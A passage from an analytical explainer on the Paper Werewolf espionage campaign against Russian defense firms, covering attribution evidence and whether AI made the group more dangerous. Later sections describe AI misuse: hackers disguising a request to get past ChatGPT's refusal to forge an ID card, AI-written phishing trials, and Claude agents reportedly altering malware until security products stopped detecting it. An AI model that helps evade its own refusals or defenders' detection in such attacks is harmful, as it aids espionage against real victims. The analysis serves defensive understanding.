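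Vicens's remark about Ukraine and its allies seeking a military advantage goes further than this evidence. The article places the remark alongside Ukraine's recent drone attacks on defense suppliers and the peace talks then under way, but the only support for it in the article is the choice of targets and a possible connection with an older group called Cloud Atlas. Many readers would guess the same and may well be right, but Fishbein's position, which leaves any link to a state open, is better supported.

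### Kaspersky's three clusters and Cloud Atlas

The possible connection comes from a study that Kaspersky published in September 2025. *Notes of cyber inspector*, the public summary, covers groups that "identify themselves as pro-Ukrainian" and attack Russian organizations. Kaspersky sorted them into three clusters, using "cluster" to mean a set of groups, whereas BI.ZONE uses it to mean a set of intrusions.

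| Cluster | Who is in it | How the groups relate |
|---|---|---|
| I | Activist hackers, and groups that mix activism with crime | They share servers, programs and even the same typed commands |
| II | Espionage groups, from simple to sophisticated | Their methods differ from the activists' |
| III | Other activist hackers | Kaspersky saw no cooperation with the other groups |

The description "identify themselves as pro-Ukrainian" fits the activists, who publish their successes, but it fits the spies in the second cluster poorly, because such groups rarely say who they are. The summary doesn't explain how Kaspersky determined what the spies believe.

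The summary names Cloud Atlas but not Paper Werewolf. Only partners and customers can get the full report, so the public evidence for a connection is one sentence by Vicens, who wrote that Kaspersky had found "potential overlaps" between the two groups. Vicens didn't say whether they shared servers, tools or only targets. The overlap could be only that both groups spy on Russian industry with phishing emails.

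The campaign that Fishbein found would fit part of Kaspersky's description of the simpler groups in the second cluster, which rely on scripts and hide their servers behind services such as Cloudflare. Many other hackers do the same, and the summary doesn't show where Kaspersky placed Paper Werewolf.

#### What is known about Cloud Atlas

Cloud Atlas has been active since at least 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea and war began in eastern Ukraine. Most of its targets are government, industrial and research organizations in Russia and Belarus. *Cloud Werewolf spearphishes for government employees in Russia and Belarus*, which uses BI.ZONE's name for the group, calls it a "state-sponsored threat actor" but doesn't name the state.

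Vicens called Cloud Atlas pro-Ukrainian and cited the Israeli security company Check Point, which found that the group targets pro-Russian entities in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Paper Werewolf's Uzbek targets would fit that pattern. Kaspersky found that groups such as Cloud Atlas also had targets elsewhere in Europe and Asia and in the Middle East, and mentioned traces of infections in Slovakia and Serbia in 2024. Ukraine could want information from all these places, but so could several other countries interested in Russia and its friends.

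Cloud Atlas has targeted Russian weapons makers. *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q4 2025* (2026), a review by Kaspersky's industrial security team, ICS CERT, summarizes F6's finding that files linked to the group's servers appeared to be aimed at Russian defense companies. The review calls several activist groups pro-Ukrainian but doesn't describe Cloud Atlas or Paper Werewolf that way. The omission may mean nothing, because the review mostly retells other companies' research.

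A link to Cloud Atlas adds little evidence that Paper Werewolf is pro-Ukrainian, because Cloud Atlas also seems to be labeled pro-Ukrainian because of whom it targets. The link would matter far more if someone had identified Cloud Atlas's employer, since researchers would then have a particular place to look for Paper Werewolf's.

#### Why an overlap can mislead

The Cloud Atlas case also shows how two unrelated groups can end up using the same servers. In late 2025, Positive Technologies found Cloud Atlas distributing malware from hacked websites that Mustard Tempest, a criminal group, was using at the same time. Mustard Tempest sells access to computers and networks it has broken into. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) relays two possible explanations: either Cloud Atlas hacked the websites itself, or it bought access to them.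 If it bought access, its use of the same websites is not evidence that the two groups share loyalties.

Kaspersky has stronger evidence of cooperation in another case. In networks attacked by the pro-Ukrainian group 4BID, it found backdoors associated with two other groups. A shared supplier is a less likely explanation when two or three groups are in the same victim's network, especially when this happens repeatedly. But Kaspersky ICS CERT says these groups may also have been working in parallel toward similar goals. Nobody has published comparable evidence about Paper Werewolf and Cloud Atlas.

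### The other groups of February 2026

The two other groups that used Starlink or drone training as bait that month were Versatile Werewolf, which Kaspersky calls HeartlessSoul, and Eagle Werewolf, which BI.ZONE had not described before. Eagle Werewolf took over a real Telegram channel about drones, announced a way to activate Starlink terminals and sent malware through a fake support account. Its program also prompted users to enter their terminal details and a phone number.

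BI.ZONE saw no sign of direct coordination between the three groups. A simpler explanation than one agency giving them all the same assignment is that they were reacting to the same news. If many people in Russia suddenly needed Starlink access, any group that wanted to spy on them could think of offering it.

Kaspersky ICS CERT has since found signs of a closer connection between two of the three: overlaps between HeartlessSoul's servers and Paper Werewolf's. The review doesn't describe the overlaps, so they could be anything from a server that both groups controlled to rented space at the same company. A single table entry in BI.ZONE's February report lists Versatile Werewolf as a user of EchoGather. That entry is still probably a mistake, but the overlaps make this a little less obvious.

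The two findings can both be right. BI.ZONE looked for coordination in one month's attacks, while Kaspersky compared servers, and groups can share a supplier or a customer without planning anything together. A shared customer would fit the data they collect. Kaspersky believes HeartlessSoul mainly aims to collect geospatial data, meaning information tied to places on a map, and Paper Werewolf's tools collect map files too. If one military service wanted both sets of data, the groups might not need to know about each other. This is a guess, and it wouldn't identify the service.

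### What would settle it

An official claim of responsibility would be the most direct evidence. If a Ukrainian agency announced that it had run the group and published documents from a known victim, few people would doubt it. A claim without documents would be weaker evidence, since a country at war has a motive to take credit for others' successes. An agency that was still using the group would also have a strong reason to stay silent.

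A leak from Paper Werewolf could reveal more, depending on what it contained. In 2026 Kaspersky found a private store of source code belonging to BO Team, one of the groups whose tools were found on 4BID's victims' systems. The code let researchers study BO Team's main backdoor in detail, but source code rarely shows who pays the programmer. Internal messages, payment records or lists of requested documents would be much more useful. PaperGrabber reports its activity to a Telegram chat, so anyone who obtained that chat might learn which files the operators wanted and perhaps who asked for them.

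An indictment can name both the hackers and their employer. The United States has charged Yutek-NN, a private Russian company, with spying for the Russian government, according to Malfors' *Identifying Yutek-NN Personnel Linked to Past Cyber Campaigns Serving Russian State Interests* (2026). Security companies had known the hackers only by invented names such as Void Blizzard. The case also shows that a private company can spy for a state, so finding that Paper Werewolf's members work at one would not rule out Ukraine's involvement.

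Identifying people is often easier than showing who directed them. Malfors traced email campaigns from 2021 against supporters of the Russian opposition to two men who later worked at Yutek-NN, and named one of them as the one who controlled the accounts and servers. But it had only "low confidence" in its conclusion about who was behind their work and whether they served interests linked to the FSB and the president's office.

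Paper Werewolf is also less likely to be tried in a court that outsiders trust. The United States has sanctioned some of the companies named on the ministry letter and has little reason to prosecute people for spying on them. Russia has a strong reason to prosecute them, but foreign observers would want to see the evidence before accepting its account of a Ukrainian operation.

The use of stolen information could provide a different kind of proof. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes Amazon's research into hackers who broke into street cameras in Jerusalem a few days before missiles hit the same neighborhoods. If Paper Werewolf stole a Russian factory's plans and Ukraine then struck the building they showed, the sequence would be hard to dismiss if it happened more than once. Ukraine has attacked Russian defense suppliers with drones, but no one has publicly connected any of those attacks with files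 the group stole.

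## Did AI make the hackers more dangerous?

The AI-made invitation probably did very little to make Paper Werewolf more dangerous. AI may have helped the group more with its emails or code, but the only published sign of that is one small program from 2026.

This is a question about uplift, or how much better an attacker does with AI than the same attacker would without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who abused its Claude models, defines uplift in terms of harm and looks for it in an attack's speed, scale and depth (roughly, how far the attacker gets into its targets).

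To judge whether AI made Paper Werewolf more dangerous, analysts have to compare what the group did with an AI-made invitation to an estimate of what it would have done without one. How much a group uses AI doesn't show how much it benefits, since a beginner may gain more from a few good answers than a skilled group gains from daily use.

### What the group could do anyway

The group's earlier attacks make it easier than usual to estimate how much AI helped. In July 2025 it sent fake ministry letters that no report describes as AI-made, and without an image generator that autumn, it would presumably have sent another. The letter about prices, which it did send that autumn, is the same kind of decoy unless a chatbot wrote it.

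AI probably saved the hackers little time. A forger copying a real invitation in a word processor might need an hour or two, while an image generator might take a few minutes. These times are guesses, but the food-delivery domain was already six weeks old when the Excel add-in appeared on VirusTotal, so saving two hours would hardly have changed the timetable.

There is also no sign that AI helped the hackers attack on a larger scale. AI makes it easy to produce a different invitation for every officer or factory, but the two scripts Fishbein found contain the same one. Other versions may exist that nobody has uploaded. Nor is there any sign that the invitation gave the hackers deeper access, since the backdoor was already starting when the invitation opened. No one has documented a theft.

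The invitation's faults could even have hurt the group by alarming a reader, though it was the add-in that led Fishbein to the campaign.

The best argument that AI made the hackers somewhat more dangerous is that it made it easy to change the subject of their decoys. BI.ZONE had published pictures of the ministry letters in August, so a security team at a defense company might have been watching for another. A concert invitation was new, and AI let the hackers make one without finding a real invitation to copy. But they also kept using a ministry letter, so they can't have been very worried about their decoys being recognized.

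### Experiments on AI-written phishing

AI's value to attackers is better documented for emails. A language model can write fluent text in many languages within seconds and produce as many versions as the attacker wants. To measure how often such text fools people, researchers have sent out AI-written phishing emails with harmless links and counted the clicks.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, ran an early trial with 101 people, whom they recruited mostly around universities. (Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person or organization.) The participants expected marketing emails. The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

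- 12 percent clicked on an ordinary spam email
- 54 percent clicked on an email by human experts
- 54 percent clicked on emails that AI wrote without help
- 56 percent clicked on emails that AI wrote with some human help

The tie between AI and the experts is less impressive than it looks, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI searched the web for each person and wrote to them individually. The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, so a result of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 72 percent. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same numbers for the same 101 people, so this journal version is not a second experiment.

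A much larger trial had a different result. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Their program searched the web for a target's email address, wrote a short profile of the person and composed an email based on it. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, with five minutes to read about each target and two minutes to write. Other employees received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by AI.

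| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | Chance that at least one of ten recipients clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 94% |
| Personal, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 67% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 32% |

(The paper gives 10.0 percent for the personal AI emails, apparently because it counts those that never arrived.)

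The last column is a calculation added to the paper's results, and it assumes each recipient decides independently. It matters because spies may need only one person to let them in. If they write to 100 people, even the generic emails would get at least one click about 98 percent of the time. Persuasive writing therefore makes the most difference in a small mailing, where the human did best.

AI's advantage was speed and low cost. Each email took about 45 seconds on a single graphics processor and cost about three cents, while the researcher needed almost 12 hours for the 100 emails. A spy group with a few dozen targets and weeks to prepare can still write its emails by hand, which isn't possible for a criminal who wants to reach 50,000 people. Czybik and colleagues think the method will appeal most to criminals who want many victims rather than particular ones.

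Personal details in the emails also raised the click rate by less than the headline figure, and a fairer estimate is that they roughly doubled it. The paper says they almost tripled it, and BIFOLD's press release, *AI Goes Phishing*, says they raised it by a factor of 2.4. But most of the people who got a generic email were employees about whom the search had found nothing, and those employees clicked less often than the others. Among employees with some information online, between 3.3 and 7.6 percent clicked on the generic emails, depending on the group.

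More information about the recipients didn't make the emails better. About 12 percent of people with short or medium profiles clicked, compared with only about 6 percent of those with long ones. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had more facts, it strayed from them and wrote vaguer emails.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers rate AI-written phishing emails that contained up to four levels of information about their jobs. Each extra level raised the odds that a worker would choose to open the link by 28 percent, so the odds about doubled between the lowest level and the highest. Wrong or vague details made workers suspicious. But the workers knew every email was fake, and they only said what they would do.

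That survey had no human-written emails for comparison, so it measures the value of personal details rather than of AI. Heiding and Lermen (2025) also made no such comparison in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom clicked. This shows that AI-written emails can fool people, but human-written ones might have fooled just as many.

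Commercial data deserves more caution. Hoxhunt, which sells security training, has compared AI-written and human-written phishing since 2023. According to Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025), everyone in the comparison had taken Hoxhunt's training. In the latest round, about 2.8 percent fell for the AI emails, slightly fewer than in March 2023. The models had improved a great deal in those two years, but the trainees may also have become better at spotting phishing.

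Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Francia and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Czybik and colleagues chose small models that run on an attacker's own hardware. Today's best models would probably do better, and the human writer's 24 percent suggests there was room to improve.

None of the experiments involved Russian defense workers. A language model's fluent Russian is also less useful to hackers who already speak the language. If Paper Werewolf's members are Ukrainian, they could probably write better Russian than the text on the invitation, so a model would save them time rather than give them a new ability.

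### Why a good email is not a good decoy

The concert invitation opened only after the target had let the attackers in, so these click rates do not apply to it.

The right measure of a decoy is how many people report it, and how soon. None of these trials measured that, but a company could in a training exercise. Employees would open a harmless attachment that displayed either a clean document or a flawed one, and the company would count the calls to its IT department. The difference might be small, since many people close an irrelevant document without looking at the stamp.

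Francia and colleagues found that, among workers who didn't intend to click, those who saw more personal emails were less likely to choose to report them and more likely to delete them. If people treat decoys the same way, a plausible one could give the hackers more time. By that standard, the dull letter about prices was probably the better decoy, and it shows no sign of AI.

The click rates would be more relevant to the missing emails that presumably delivered the files. Even in those emails, AI could supply only part of what made the group's known emails convincing, because good writing can't replace the hacked account of a real company.

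### What other hackers have done with AI

In another case from July 2025, the targets did see an AI-made forgery before they clicked. Genians (2025), a South Korean security company, reported that Kimsuky, a spy group linked to North Korea, had used ChatGPT to forge a military identity card. According to *North Korean hackers used AI to target South Korean military* (Hwang, 2025), the emails asked recipients to review sample designs for civilian employees' cards, so the forged card was part of the pretext.

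The deepfake attack on South Korean institutions is the closest parallel to the concert invitation, with a military theme and a forged picture, but the forgery came at a stage where it was more useful to the hackers. AI may still have helped them only modestly, because people forged identity cards long before AI. The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025) describes the attack as an attempt and reports no successful break-in.

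Criminals have used AI more heavily to prepare attacks. Rapid7's *From a Single Alert to 1,000 Files* (2026) describes 1,048 files on a server that criminals had left open to the internet. The files included 453 shortcuts made to look like invoices, contracts and other office documents, hundreds of tests of how such files appear on a victim's screen, and neatly written guides. One campaign on the server imitated a Mexican government website and had recorded 2,384 interactions. These can't be counted as victims, because one person can account for several interactions and some may have come from researchers or the criminals themselves.

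Rapid7 says the criminals certainly used AI, and the guides support this. In one, the writer asks the reader to try some tests and report which ones worked, so that the writer can add them to a tool. That sounds like a chatbot talking to its user, although one criminal could have written it for another. The hundreds of shortcut files are weaker evidence, because a short ordinary program can produce many variants of a file. Still, the server is an example of what using AI for scale might look like, and nothing similar has turned up from the Paper Werewolf campaign.

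#### AI throughout an operation

The strongest example in Anthropic's September 2026 report resembles the Paper Werewolf campaign, but with Ukraine as the main target. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 spied on Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and on companies that make drones and their parts. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

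GTG-20006 used AI at every stage. Claude helped it find targets, run its phishing, work inside victims' networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products began to recognize its malware, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) changed the malware until the products no longer recognized it. The group targeted more than 20 organizations. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system.

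The claim that AI made the hackers more dangerous is more plausible here. When defenders learn to recognize a group's malware, they normally gain some time because the group has to write something new. Automation shortens that delay, but Anthropic doesn't quantify the difference. If the group is Midnight Blizzard, it was breaking into governments' email long before it had Claude and would have stolen some of this material anyway.

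AI can make a bigger difference to hackers who start with fewer skills or resources. Anthropic says a French-speaking activist working alone used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. According to Anthropic, operations like those in its report would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. If that is right, it supports Fishbein's point about a lower barrier far better than the concert invitation does.

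Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical misuse. The company sells Claude, so it has some interest in portraying the model as powerful, though most companies would be reluctant to announce that spies use their product.

Using AI for more of an attack doesn't guarantee success, either. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations in 2025, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

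### AI in the group's own code

The only Paper Werewolf program that BI.ZONE suspects was partly written by AI is a small Python loader from March 2026. The same archive contained a second loader, written in C++, that works in much the same way. So even if AI wrote the first, the group apparently had another way to do the same job, and AI might have saved it an afternoon of programming.

Both loaders start a third file, a custom program for controlling an infected computer. It has more than 25 commands, including ones for taking screenshots and reading keystrokes. This program is the dangerous part of the set, and BI.ZONE doesn't suggest that AI helped write it.

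Other uses of AI could easily have gone unnoticed, because a programmer can tidy up or rewrite what an AI tool produces. The group's new tools in the spring of 2026 were written in at least five programming languages. That variety could mean the group had started using AI, which makes it much easier to work in an unfamiliar language, but it could equally mean that the group has several programmers or borrows from open-source projects, as Paper Werewolf has done for years.

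BI.ZONE is more confident that AI helped Versatile Werewolf, one of the groups that used Starlink and drone training as bait in February 2026. Its report on those attacks says that the group builds tools with generative AI and that this speeds up its work. One of the tools is SoullessRAT, a backdoor that can run commands, copy files and take screenshots. The Paper Werewolf loader suspected of being made with AI only starts a program of this kind.

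The two groups can be roughly compared that month, because both used the same bait but BI.ZONE noted AI only in Versatile Werewolf's tools. Nobody has published how many people either group infected, so the comparison can't show whether AI gave better results. But it suggests that Paper Werewolf could react to the news as quickly as Versatile Werewolf, which was using AI to save time.

### Is misuse the problem, or the technology?

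Fishbein sees the core problem as misuse rather than the technology. The concert invitation fits that view well, because a request to write it would have given a model no reason to refuse.

ChatGPT normally refuses to make identity cards like the North Korean one, according to Hwang, and the hackers apparently got around this by disguising their request. A request for a concert invitation needs no disguise, because malicious and legitimate messages "can be identical in form", as Heiding and Lermen put it.

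An AI company could block its model from drawing state emblems and official stamps. In this case, that might have helped the hackers, because they would have had to paste in the real eagle emblem, making the forgery better.

AI developers' choices still affect how easy the technology is to misuse and how likely anyone is to discover the misuse. Developers decide whether generated images carry a hidden watermark, how long to keep records, how carefully to check customers, and whether to let people download a model and run it without supervision.

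The distinction also becomes harder to maintain as AI does more of the work. The image generator made a harmless picture that people then used in an attack. In the case of GTG-20006, Claude itself ran commands on victims' systems. Those requests were steps in a break-in, so a model or its maker has a much better chance of recognizing them than a request for a harmless picture. People still chose the targets and bear the blame, but "misuse" doesn't fully describe an attack in which the tool did much of the hacking.

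### What AI companies can detect

An AI company sees more of an attack when the attacker relies more on its model. Because GTG-20006 did so much through Claude, Anthropic could describe the group's targets, its tools, some of the data it stole and one operator's online nickname. Anthropic disrupted the operation and shared its findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

Someone who asks for one concert invitation reveals almost nothing, so companies are likely to miss light users, who probably also gain the least from AI. A light user might become noticeable by asking for more, such as a series of letters from different ministries, or code that opens a document while quietly starting another program. Any of these requests can be innocent, and a company that investigated all of them would mostly be reading honest people's work.

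Once an attack is public, an AI company can search its records for a match, and here it could use Fishbein's picture of the invitation. The published fingerprint of the PDF would not help, because the picture had a different fingerprint before the hackers put it into a PDF. Data inside the forged identity card did point to ChatGPT, according to Briefly's *Nork snoops whip up fake military ID with help from ChatGPT*, a summary of press coverage. Such a trace comes too late to stop the attack, but investigators can use it to work out which company to ask.

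The company may then find the wrong person. Programs connect to AI models with a key, a long code that works like a password and identifies the customer to bill. Anthropic found a criminal trade in stolen keys, which let attackers use the models under another customer's name and at that customer's expense. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign. Blocking a stolen key cuts off both the attacker and the customer it belongs to, and the attacker may have other keys.

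Attackers can avoid all of this by running a downloaded model. Czybik and colleagues used such models in their experiment because a careful attacker would, but in a small side test ChatGPT wrote better profiles of people than the downloaded models did. If Paper Werewolf also used a downloaded model to stay hidden from an AI company, the faults in the invitation were partly a result of that choice.

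Defenses on the recipient's side may also catch an attack. In the 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet check 363 phishing emails, and it recognized 97 percent of them. It also correctly cleared all 18 legitimate emails, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15 percent. Mail filters already in use can do far worse at catching attacks. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one of their 3,949 emails.

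Even perfect text analysis would have found little wrong with the concert invitation. The danger was in the script that carried it, and security software can examine that script without knowing whether a person or an AI drew the invitation's eagle.
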